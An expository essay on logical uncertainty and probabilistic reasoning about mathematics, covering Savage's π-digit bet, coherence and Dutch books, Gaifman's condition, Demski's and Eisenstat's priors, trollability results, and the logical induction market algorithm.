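# Logical Uncertainty and Which Logic an Intelligent Agent Needs

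## What logical uncertainty is and what an agent's designer must decide

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs, or about what a known computation will output. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a standard example in 1967, in which a person must bet money on a remote digit of π. The definition of π fixes every digit, so the answer is not random, but a sensible person who has not computed the digit will put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. Savage raised the case as a difficulty for his own theory of probability, which would require the bettor to compute the digit first, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

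*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical from empirical uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program the observer knows. If the program's input depends on a coin toss in another room, the observer's uncertainty about the output is empirical, and someone has to look at the coin to remove it. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, the uncertainty is logical, and the observer needs only time to think. Most real situations involve both kinds.

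The standard theory of rational belief has tools for the coin and none for the digit. Seeing why takes a few notions from logic.

### Formal systems, proofs and undecidable sentences

A formal system is a precise language with axioms and rules of proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, whose language has symbols for zero, for "the next number after" (written S), and for addition and multiplication. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is a theorem. In the proof that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 is written as S(0). The axiom x + S(y) = S(x + y) turns S(0) + S(0) into S(S(0) + 0), and the axiom x + 0 = x turns that into S(S(0)), which is 2. A program can check a proof line by line, and a program that runs forever can print every theorem of the system, one after another.

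Some sentences never appear on that printout, and neither do their negations. By Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, any consistent system has such undecidable sentences if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. For Peano arithmetic, one example is the sentence that encodes "Peano arithmetic is consistent".

By contrast, the sentence about a digit of π that Savage's bettor faces has a proof or a refutation, though a long one. Writing down each step of a computation that halts produces a proof, so the system proves or refutes every claim about the computation's output.

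### Coherent probabilities

Degrees of belief over the sentences of a formal system are coherent if they meet two conditions, which Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, state as follows:

- If φ is a theorem, then P(φ) = 1.
- If the system proves that φ and ψ cannot both hold, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Other familiar rules follow. The sentence "φ or not-φ" is a theorem and its two halves exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not-φ) = 1. If the system proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and not-ψ exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not-ψ) ≤ 1. Since P(not-ψ) = 1 − P(ψ), this gives P(φ) ≤ P(ψ), which means a coherent agent is never more confident in a statement than in its consequences.

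That last inequality rules out Savage's sensible bettor. Let φ be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose φ is true. Then φ is a theorem, and a theorem follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent believer must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, which means P(φ) = 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applied to not-φ makes P(φ) = 0, so a probability of one in ten is incoherent either way. Within pure arithmetic, only undecidable sentences can have intermediate probabilities. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment amounts to a weighted mixture of all the complete and consistent ways of extending the system, and every theorem holds in all of them.

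An agent can't make an exception for π and stay coherent about everything else. The LessWrong forum's reference page *Logical Uncertainty* shows why. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to each possible parity of the googolth digit of π (a googol is 10 to the power 100). One of the two statements is false, and in classical logic a false arithmetical statement implies everything, for instance that the bettor will win a billion dollars. By the inequality, the win must have probability at least 0.5, so the bet is worth at least half a billion dollars. A single uncertain digit therefore distorts the agent's beliefs about unrelated things. To avoid this, the agent has to loosen the inequality, at least for implications it has not yet proved. I. J. Good, Ian Hacking and Gaifman all proposed weaker requirements of this general sort. Garrabrant and colleagues object in *Logical Induction* that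 such requirements don't settle which probabilities the agent should have before it finds a proof.

### The Dutch book argument and logical omniscience

The best-known argument for coherence, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own degrees of belief but together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has degree of belief 0.51 in S and 0.51 in not-S. The agent will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent spends $1.02 to receive $1.

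The same argument works against ignorance of mathematics. Suppose the digit is odd, and the agent gives "odd" probability 0.5. The agent will sell, for 51 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the digit is odd. The ticket pays in every logically possible case, so the agent is certain to lose 49 cents. Anyone who can add can exploit the agent with 0.51 on both sides, but exploiting this one takes a bookmaker who knows the digit. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares logic to a tree that grows from its axioms, where the danger to a limited reasoner comes from somebody who has explored other branches. An argument that counted only bets a similarly limited opponent could find would require much less than coherence, and logical induction starts from that idea.

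Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, finds the argument's weak point in the words "whatever happens", because the argument yields full coherence only if the cases that count are exactly the logically possible ones. Pettigrew's counterexample is a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and has to assess Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". The student starts out less than certain and grows more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true, and it would be odd to call this irrational. Until the last row is done, the student has not ruled out a case in which the law fails, so a loss in every case but that one is not a sure loss from the student's point of view. This seems right about the student, but we then have to decide which impossible cases an agent may still treat as possible. Pettigrew still requires full coherence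 of ideal agents with no limits on computation or storage.

How much logic the argument covers depends partly on which version of the axioms one chooses. According to the main Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some versions require certainty about all logical truths, and others only about truths of propositional logic, which can be checked with truth tables. Even the narrower versions are demanding, because the truth table for a formula with 100 letters has 2^100 rows, too many for any computer to fill in.

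Logical omniscience is philosophers' term for the idealisation that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Under this idealisation, someone who accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them, including those that give each digit of π. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book on the logic of knowledge, and notes that knowing every consequence is only one form of it. Formal models of knowledge often assume, for example, that someone who knows a statement also knows every logically equivalent statement.

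### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

For arithmetic, the obstacle to omniscience is more serious than a lack of computing speed. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's demands that any logic of scientific belief have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and probabilities that a reasoner can access. They prove that no computable assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic is coherent, however long the program takes over each sentence.

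The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute coherent probabilities to any desired accuracy.

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic. The first sentence and its negation have probabilities that sum to 1, so at least one of them is above zero. Compute both more and more accurately until one is visibly positive, and keep that one.
2. For each later sentence, keep either it or its negation, whichever turns out to have positive probability jointly with everything kept so far. At least one always does.
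3. The kept sentences never contradict each other or the axioms, because a combination that the system refutes has probability 0. For the same reason they include every theorem. And they settle every sentence one way or the other.

The program would thus have produced a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. J. Barkley Rosser's strengthened form of Gödel's theorem implies that no program can do this.

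Being certain of all theorems is uncomputable only when the agent must also obey the addition rule. A shorter argument, which Mercier and colleagues give informally in their conclusion, is that an agent certain of all theorems needs some way to recognise theorems, and no program recognises them all while rejecting everything else. This argument is incomplete on its own, because an agent that gave probability 1 to every sentence would be certain of all theorems without having to recognise them. A coherent agent may also be certain of some undecidable sentences, so its certainties need not coincide with the theorems.

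A program can meet a weaker requirement by outputting a sequence of guesses for each sentence that converges to a coherent probability. Mercier and colleagues construct an example but are unimpressed by it, because no one ever knows how far the current guess is from the limit, or on which side. Statisticians also rely on limits, but they usually have some guarantee about how fast their estimates converge. A program can't produce ever-better lower bounds for every sentence either. It would then also produce them for every negation, which would give upper bounds and make the probabilities computable, which they are not.

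Convergence also allows a lot of bad reasoning before the limit. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm could give a sentence any probability until it finds a proof, then jump to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. If the sentence is about a computation too slow to run, such an algorithm would give a good probability only after it was no longer useful.

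### Where agents meet the problem

Chess is a clear practical case of logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, recall that Claude Shannon described an idealised solution in 1950, which was to build the tree of all possible continuations and reason backwards from the final positions. The tree is far too large to build, so a player can know the rules and see the whole board but still not know whether White wins with best play, and must choose moves based on an estimate.

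Programmers are in the same position when they choose between two algorithms. One algorithm's running time may grow with the square of the amount of data and the other's more slowly, yet the first may still be faster on a particular dataset. Programmers could run both to find out, but then choosing would no longer save any time.

Logical uncertainty also affects ordinary learning from experience. To test a hypothesis by Bayes' rule, an agent needs to know how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, which requires working out what the hypothesis implies. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the exact initial state of its universe, and so has no empirical uncertainty, but can derive only a few of the consequences. When such an agent sees something surprising, it may not be able to tell whether its theory predicted it.

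Mathematicians routinely face logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (2016) opens with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was unproved but had a good deal of evidence behind it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof produced with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. While others were still examining the code, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that it was correct at 98 to 99 percent, according to the news report *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). He also warned that the checkers had to establish that the code proved the intended hypothesis. That doubt is about what a formal sentence means,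 so a machine check of the steps cannot remove it. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

### Three design decisions

Since full coherence is unattainable, an agent's designer must decide what to put in its place. One decision is whether to build deduction in or leave the agent to learn it. The designer can give the agent rules of proof, or theorems from a separate prover. Alternatively, the designer can give it only a general method of learning, so that it learns regularities in mathematics the same way it would learn them in the weather.

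The designer also has to choose a logic, whether for the agent's own use or for analyzing what it does. In classical logic, every statement is either true or false, whether or not anyone can tell which. In intuitionist logic, a statement can be asserted only if a construction proves it, so one cannot assume that every statement or its negation holds. Under finitism, only statements that a finite calculation can check have a definite meaning or a secure proof. The choice makes no difference for a single digit of π, because a finite calculation gives the answer. It matters for a sentence such as "somewhere in π there are a googol consecutive 7s", because failing to find such a run so far doesn't show whether one exists. The choice also affects the probabilities, because the rule P(φ) + P(not-φ) = 1 rests on the classical theorem "φ or not-φ".

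The designer must also decide where in the learning algorithm the logic acts. It can constrain all of the agent's beliefs at once, as coherence does. It can also supply data for the agent to learn from, limit which hypotheses the agent considers, be part of the rule the agent uses to pick an action, or stay outside the agent in a proof checker that grades its output. These options require vastly different amounts of computation. No program can enforce coherence over all of arithmetic, but checking one finished proof of 17 million lines took about a day.

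## Probabilities over all the sentences of a formal theory

The most direct way to build deduction into an agent is to make classical logic part of its belief state. The designer picks a formal theory, assigns a probability to each of its sentences, and requires the assignment to be coherent. The agent then learns by Bayes' rule. When it accepts a new sentence, it rules out the possibilities in which that sentence is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. No program can compute a coherent assignment for arithmetic, so researchers define an ideal prior (the agent's starting probabilities) and study how closely a program can approach it.

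### Gaifman's condition

Coherence leaves a gap between a general statement and its instances. An agent can be certain of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and still coherently doubt "φ(x) for every x". This is because the axioms of arithmetic also have unintended interpretations, which contain extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, introduced a condition that closes the gap. For whole numbers it reads:

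P(φ(x) for every x) = the limit, as n grows, of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n))

Gaifman's condition determines whether an agent can learn general laws from examples. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) works this out for higher-order logic, in which "for every" can range over properties and functions as well as objects. A general claim implies all its instances, so by Bayes' rule its probability after n successful checks is P(claim) divided by P(first n instances). Suppose the claim's initial probability is 0.1. Under Gaifman's condition, the divisor falls towards 0.1 as n grows, so the claim's probability climbs towards 1. If the condition fails and the divisor levels off at 0.2, the claim's probability never exceeds 0.5. If the initial probability is 0, no evidence can raise it.

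Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior learns every general claim in this way if and only if it satisfies Gaifman's condition and initially gives each claim a positive probability. They also prove that such priors exist. These results leave aside claims that hold only in interpretations with extra, unnameable objects.

For mathematics, though, Gaifman's condition is far too strong. A finite calculation settles any arithmetical statement without unbounded quantifiers, so coherence gives the true ones probability 1. If φ(n) is true for every n, the condition then gives "φ(x) for every x" probability 1 too. Repeating the argument one quantifier at a time gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, including those that the axioms leave undecided. An agent that meets the condition can be uncertain about whether all ravens are black, but not about any question in number theory.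 No program can compute the agent's probabilities, even as the limit of successive approximations, because the approximations would have to converge to the truth value of every arithmetical sentence, which a theorem of Alfred Tarski's rules out.

Hutter and colleagues note that Gaifman's condition is also incompatible with keeping an open mind, in the sense of giving positive probability to every sentence that is true under some interpretation. For example, by Gödel's theorem the axioms of Peano arithmetic do not refute the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", so it is true under some interpretation. But for each number n, the axioms prove that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction, so Gaifman's condition forces the sentence's probability to 0.

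### Demski's prior

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), keeps the open mind. The prior comes from an imaginary process that builds a random theory, starting from whatever axioms the designer likes:

1. Draw a sentence at random, using a lottery in which long sentences are rarer than short ones.
2. If the sentence contradicts those kept so far, throw it away. Otherwise keep it.
3. Go back to step 1, forever.

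P(S) is the probability that the process ever keeps S. A theorem can't contradict anything the process has kept, so the process eventually draws and keeps it, and its probability is 1. The process eventually keeps exactly one of any sentence and its negation, so each run grows into a complete and consistent theory. The prior is a weighted mixture of these theories, with the most weight on those that follow from a few short sentences. Any sentence the axioms don't refute has a positive probability, because the process might draw it first.

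Given the conflict above, this prior must violate Gaifman's condition. Demski concedes that the probability of a general claim therefore need not approach 1 as more of its instances are confirmed.

No program can carry out step 2. An exhaustive search will eventually find any contradiction in a set of sentences, but it never ends if the set is consistent. Demski's approximation therefore gives each check a time limit. To estimate P(A), it draws sentences, backs up whenever it finds a contradiction within the limit, and stops when it has kept either A or not-A. It records which one it kept, raises the limit, and starts again with an empty list. The share of runs that end in A converges to P(A), because the search will find any given contradiction once the limit is high enough. But at any given moment, nobody can tell how many of the runs so far rest on contradictions that the search missed,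 so nobody can know how far off the estimate is.

Like those flawed runs, people often have inconsistent beliefs. Marin Mersenne wrongly believed that 2^67 − 1 was prime. Combined with his other beliefs about multiplication, this implied that 0 = 1, yet he continued to reason well. Demski hopes the approximation would also behave sensibly when its beliefs are inconsistent. If a theorem's proof is too long to find within the limit, the approximation treats the theorem like any other unsettled sentence, so the theorem's probability should tend to rise as the agent confirms instances of it. Demski says that this can't be made precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

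### Ninety percent of the cases

In December 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, held a workshop on which properties a mathematical prior should have besides coherence. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013) lists the properties the participants agreed on. The prior should be computable and quick to update. Its probabilities should converge as the agent considers more sentences, and it should not give negligible probability to short sentences that might be true. It should also take account of statistical evidence, so that an agent that learns that 90% of a long list of statements are true gives any particular one a probability of about 0.9, unless logical constraints require a different value.

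Paul Christiano pointed out that Demski's prior seems to fail the last test. Suppose the agent learns that exactly 90% of 10^100 logically unrelated statements φ(1), φ(2), ... are true. The process will still flip a fair coin for each φ(i) as it comes up. After about 2 × 10^99 flips, it will have made 10^99 statements false, which is all that the 90% figure allows, so the other 8 × 10^99 must be true. If the statements came up in a random order, each would have the right probability, since a fifth of them at 0.5 and the rest at 1 average out to 0.9. But the process tends to pick short sentences first. Statements about numbers that a short formula can define, even enormous ones, come up early, while the process is still flipping coins, and get a probability of about 0.5.

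Conditioning on the proportion being 90% deletes the possibilities in which it isn't. If the remaining possibilities had equal weight, they would by symmetry give every φ(i) the same probability, but the order of drawing makes their weights unequal. For example, let a, b and c be unrelated sentences, and let X be "exactly one of a, b and c is true". Suppose the process reaches a first, then X, then b, then c. A quarter of all runs keep a and X, which makes b and c false. Another quarter keep not-a and X, and these split evenly between b and c. So a is true in half of the runs that keep X, instead of the third that equal weights would give.

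Hahn's figure of 0.5 is rough because it ignores general rules. The process might also draw "φ holds for exactly the numbers that 10 does not divide", which is short and makes the 90% claim true. Rules like this move the probabilities of particular statements away from one half. The problem returns when the sequence looks random. Once the agent has seen enough of it to exclude the short rules, mostly the coin-flipping runs remain, and they are biased. The workshop's preferred fix was to have the agent learn that a φ(i) picked by the lottery is true with probability 90%, instead of learning a plain count. The language would need symbols for talking about the lottery, and Hahn reports no finished proposal.

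### Misleading an agent with true theorems

Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a large class of priors does not guarantee even that the agent's beliefs will settle down as it learns more theorems. The simplest version of the result, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, covers any computable prior that respects "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem probability 0. A troll can push such an agent's belief in an undecided sentence A arbitrarily low or high, any number of times, just by choosing which theorems to show the agent.

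The troll needs a theorem B for which the agent's P(B given A) is at most 1/2. Such a theorem always exists, because otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given A, and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. A program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences by computing these probabilities, and logicians have proved that no program can do this. The troll now proves "A implies B", which is a theorem because B is. The agent rules out the possibilities in which A is true and B is false. These make up at least half the probability of A and none of the probability of not-A, so the odds on A fall by at least half. If the odds began at even, ten such theorems bring them below 1 to 1,000. To raise the odds again, the troll does the same with not-A.

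Something like this happens to real mathematicians. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Learning this may reasonably lower someone's confidence in the axiom. The troll exploits this kind of reaction by collecting only the surprising consequences of one side.

The trick also works on sentences that the agent will later prove or refute, so the agent can be confidently wrong until then. Its beliefs about sentences that no proof will ever settle might matter much less. The trick doesn't require an adversary, because the troll stands for a bad search order in the agent's own theorem prover, as *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* points out. Demski and Garrabrant trace the problem to the prior, since no computable prior is consistent with everything that follows from the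 axioms. The agent therefore starts without a correct hypothesis for its beliefs to converge on.

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the problem was ignoring where the information came from. If somebody is handing you balls from a pit, your conclusion about the colours depends on whether they are picking at random. Sam Eisenstat's prior, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, includes a model of the source. Eisenstat uses Demski's process with two changes. Step 2 rejects a sentence only if truth tables reveal a contradiction with the earlier ones, and the agent treats the resulting sequence as the order in which it will see proofs. When the seventh proof arrives and proves S, the agent updates on "the seventh sentence in the sequence is S" rather than just on "S is true".

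This defeats the troll because any sentence still open might be drawn next. If the lottery picks S with probability 0.01 and not-S with probability 0.01, belief in S stays between 0.01 and 0.99 until something settles it. Showing the agent a thousand odd consequences of S doesn't change the chance that S itself is drawn next. Beliefs also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences the agent eventually sees proved, not on their order. They converge because the process will almost certainly draw S or not-S before it draws a sentence outside some large finite set. After a while the agent has seen every logical relation within that set that it will ever see, so later theorems hardly change its belief in S.

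Eisenstat's prior is also easier to compute than Demski's. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a program can estimate Eisenstat's prior to any chosen accuracy but can only approach Demski's in the limit. Checking truth tables for Eisenstat's still takes exponential time. This doesn't contradict the theorem that no computable assignment is coherent, because at any finite stage the agent's probabilities follow only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". They become fully coherent in the limit, provided the agent eventually sees every logical truth.

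But this protection is weak for most sentences. A reader of Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objected that the lottery's probabilities must add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a chance above, say, one in a million. A troll can still move the agent's belief in all the others between one in a million and nearly 1. The agent also expects the next proof to come from the same fixed lottery, however selective the proofs have been so far. And short sentences still tend to come first, which caused the 90% failure.

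### Two halves of the problem

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) separates two skills. One is respecting logical relations before proving them, for example that a program's output can't be both odd and even. The other is learning frequencies, for example that about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s. MIRI's researchers reported that they could solve each part separately but were still looking for one algorithm that would solve both.

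*Inductive Coherence* deals with the first. Garrabrant and colleagues consider an algorithm that revises its probabilities in rounds, and lists of sentences that some program can write out quickly, reaching the nth sentence in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Their main requirement concerns three such lists. If it is provable for each n that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true, then the probabilities the algorithm gives those three sentences in round n must approach a total of 1. (The other two requirements are that the probability of a contradiction goes to 0, and that probabilities converge along any quickly written list in which each sentence implies the next.)

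Filling two of the lists with contradictions shows that, for any quickly written list of theorems, the probability of the nth theorem in round n must approach 1, even if the proofs grow so fast that the algorithm is still far from finding them. Coherence in the limit does not guarantee this.

The algorithm that achieves this is a variant of Demski's that draws random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a finite or infinite list of sentences, and the algorithm keeps the whole list or none of it. One draw of a short program can therefore add infinitely many theorems, which Demski's original process has to draw one by one. The computation is enormous, since round n runs 2^n random programs for 2^n steps each and searches for contradictions among proofs of length up to 2^n. The guarantee limits the number of rounds the algorithm needs to learn a pattern, but not the time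 each round takes. It also doesn't cover frequencies, and Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect the algorithm to assign a probability of 10% to a remote digit of π being a 7.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) addresses the frequencies. Its predictor sees the results of small computations and predicts those of larger ones, but gets feedback only after ever-longer delays. It must decide which of a pool of forecasters to trust. The obvious method, adding up each forecaster's errors, fails. Suppose a fair coin's result counts for one prediction, a second coin's for ten, a third's for a hundred, and so on, and no one sees a result until all the predictions about that coin are in. The right forecast is always 50%. But the latest coin accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions so far, so a gambler who always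 bets on heads has a better total than the correct forecaster whenever that coin lands heads and a worse one whenever it lands tails, and the lead keeps changing forever.

Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions where they disagree, and it skips any prediction made before the result of the last one it counted was known. Each coin then counts only once, so the gambler cannot stay ahead by luck. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that if some forecaster in the pool gives the true probabilities on a subsequence of the questions, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to that forecaster's. The guarantee does not cover good forecasters that fall short of the true probabilities. Convergence can also be extremely slow, and they write that to call their bounds weak "is an understatement".

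The proof also assumes that the environment is truly random, which mathematics is not. Extending it to the digits of π would require a definition of "random as far as these limited forecasters can tell", and the researchers did not have a satisfactory one. They also did not expect EvOp to respect logic. Its probabilities for "this program outputs 1" and "this program does not output 1" need not add up to anything near 1.

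MIRI reported that the methods for one half of the problem did not help with the other half, and that the two sets of methods looked hard to combine. Later that year, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced an algorithm that works as a market and handles both halves.

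## Logical induction: a market that learns from a stream of proofs

The algorithm MIRI announced in 2016 is based on a weakened Dutch book argument. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues count only losses to betting strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out and that could win without limit while the bettor's risk stays limited. They prove that a program can avoid all such losses, and that a program that does so has both of the skills MIRI had separated.

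### Prices, theorems and traders

The construction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.7 means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 70 cents. Time passes in days, and the set-up has three parts:

- The deductive process publishes a finite list of theorems each day and never withdraws any. For Peano arithmetic, the list for day n could contain every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters.
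- The market is a program that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day.
- A trader is a program that places orders. On day n it has polynomial time (a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of n) to write a formula. The formula turns all the prices so far, including that day's, into numbers of shares to buy or sell. It must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the order.

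A trader's performance can be measured before the sentences it trades are settled. On day n, the trader has a net worth under each labelling of sentences as true or false that obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published so far true. This net worth is its cash, plus $1 for every share it holds in a sentence labelled true, minus $1 for every share it has sold in one. The net worths under all these labellings are the trader's plausible worths. A trader exploits the market if its plausible worths across all days have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and so is a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

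For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9, when its nine shares might still be worthless. From day 10 on, each share is worth $1 under every labelling, and the trader gains another 50 cents every day without limit. This trader exploits the market. A gambler who doubles the stake after every loss does not exploit the market, because the gambler's possible losses are also unlimited.

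### A trade on an implication

Suppose the deductive process has published "A implies B", but the market prices A at 0.7 and B at 0.5. A trader sells one share of A and buys one share of B, gaining 20 cents. The trader will owe $1 if A is true and collect $1 if B is true.

| A | B | Cash | Collects on B | Owes on A | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $0.20 | $1 | $1 | $0.20 |
| false | true | $0.20 | $1 | $0 | $1.20 |
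| false | false | $0.20 | $0 | $0 | $0.20 |
| true | false | $0.20 | $0 | $1 | –$0.80 (excluded by the theorem) |

The trader gains at least 20 cents in every remaining case. It can do this without knowing what A and B are about, and it profits even if no one ever proves or refutes either of them. Before the theorem appears, the last row is still possible, so the trade could lose 80 cents.

Making this trade once does not exploit the market, but making it every day would, since the guaranteed profit after n days is at least 0.20 × n dollars. A logical inductor's prices therefore can't stay as they are. (Strictly, the size of the order has to vary continuously with the prices. The trader can satisfy this by trading a number of shares equal to the price gap, here 0.2, for a guaranteed profit of 4 cents.) The market thus learns, one implication at a time, that an agent must never be more confident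 in a statement than in its consequences.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

The algorithm has to set prices that traders can't beat, although the traders' orders depend on those prices. Suppose a single trader buys 0.6 − p shares of a single sentence at price p, which means selling if p is above 0.6. At a price of 0.6 the trader does nothing, so it can't profit.

With many sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so the rule is continuous too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, the trader places no order, buys at $1 or sells at $0, and none of these can make money under any labelling.

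Without continuity there might be no such prices. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do nothing at some price in between.

The theorem establishes only that suitable prices exist, so the algorithm searches lists of fractions to find them. It stops when it finds prices at which the day's order gains at most 2^−n dollars under every labelling. Over all days, these gains add up to less than $1.

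To handle every trader at once, the algorithm combines them into one. On each day n it does the following:

1. Take the first n entries on a list of all polynomial-time traders. The list pairs every program with every possible polynomial time limit, and a program that overruns its limit makes no trade that day.
2. For each trader and each whole-dollar budget b, make a copy that scales down its orders so that it can't lose more than b dollars under any labelling still open. A copy with winnings can place larger orders, and one that has used up its budget stops trading.
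3. Multiply the orders of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and add everything up. (Beyond a certain size the budgets no longer affect the orders, so the sum is finite.)
4. Search for prices at which this combined order gains at most 2^−n dollars.

If some trader exploited the resulting market, one of its budgeted copies would too, and that copy's gains would still have no limit after being multiplied by a fixed weight. The other copies together can lose at most $2, so the combined trader would also gain without limit, which step 4 prevents.

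The weights on the traders resemble a Bayesian prior, but each trader is a trading strategy rather than a hypothesis about mathematics. A trader may use only one rule, such as that the prices of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, and its trades correct the market wherever prices break that rule. The market combines the knowledge built into many traders.

### What the theorems promise

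Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of the properties below by describing a trader that would exploit any market without them.

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high, earning at least 20 cents each time. It could limit its risk by never owning more than one share. The same trader defeats the troll from the previous section, provided that a program chooses the order of the theorems, because it would profit from every large swing in the price. The theorem gives no date by which a price will settle, and it allows any finite number of days with bad prices. A market that meets the criterion would still meet it if every price on day 23 were changed to zero.

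The limiting prices are coherent, but a program can compute only each day's prices, not their limits. On any particular day the prices may be badly incoherent. In one of the paper's examples, the price of "φ and ψ" on day 17 is 0.12 while the price of ψ is 0.01, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200 percent. (The paper's definition caps such ratios at 100 percent.)

Logical inductors also learn provable patterns before the proofs arrive. As under inductive coherence, the price of the nth theorem on a list that can be generated quickly approaches 1 on day n, however long the proofs are. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever the current theorem costs less than, say, 95 cents, wait for the proof, and then repeat. The trader would never have more than $1 at risk and would earn at least 5 cents each time, so the current theorem must eventually stop selling for less than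 95 cents. The theorem's number need not match the day, since the price of theorem number n² on day n also approaches 1.

One example in the paper is a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory can't prove this in general. Running the program on a particular input proves it for that input, so the market learns to price each instance near 1 long before anyone could finish the run. But for Peano arithmetic, the limiting price of "the output is 0, 1 or 2 for every input" is strictly between 0 and 1, because the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Logical inductors therefore fail Gaifman's condition, as Demski's prior does.

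The same kind of result covers relations between unsettled sentences. The prices of the program's three possible outputs on the nth input approach a total of 1, even if the prices don't show which output is right. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices approach a total of 3. Inductive coherence, described in the previous section, already included a rule for groups of three, but the new result covers every linear inequality between truth values that a program can write out quickly.

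When there is no better pattern to find, the market learns frequencies. The paper's example uses digits of π at positions that grow so fast that calculating the digits directly soon becomes infeasible. The price of "this digit is a 7" then approaches 10 percent, assuming that no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than that. If such a rule exists, a trader can use it and the prices should reflect it.

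The guarantee of calibration has more conditions. If a quickly written list contains infinitely many sentences that the market prices near 80 percent, a computation can settle each of them, and the proportion that are true converges, then it converges to about 80 percent. The proportion may never converge if the sentences come in ever-larger blocks that are true or false together, like the predictions about coins in the previous section. The calibration theorem then guarantees only that the market's average error comes close to zero again and again. A stronger theorem guarantees that the average error converges to zero when predictions are spaced widely enough that the market learns each result before it makes the next prediction.

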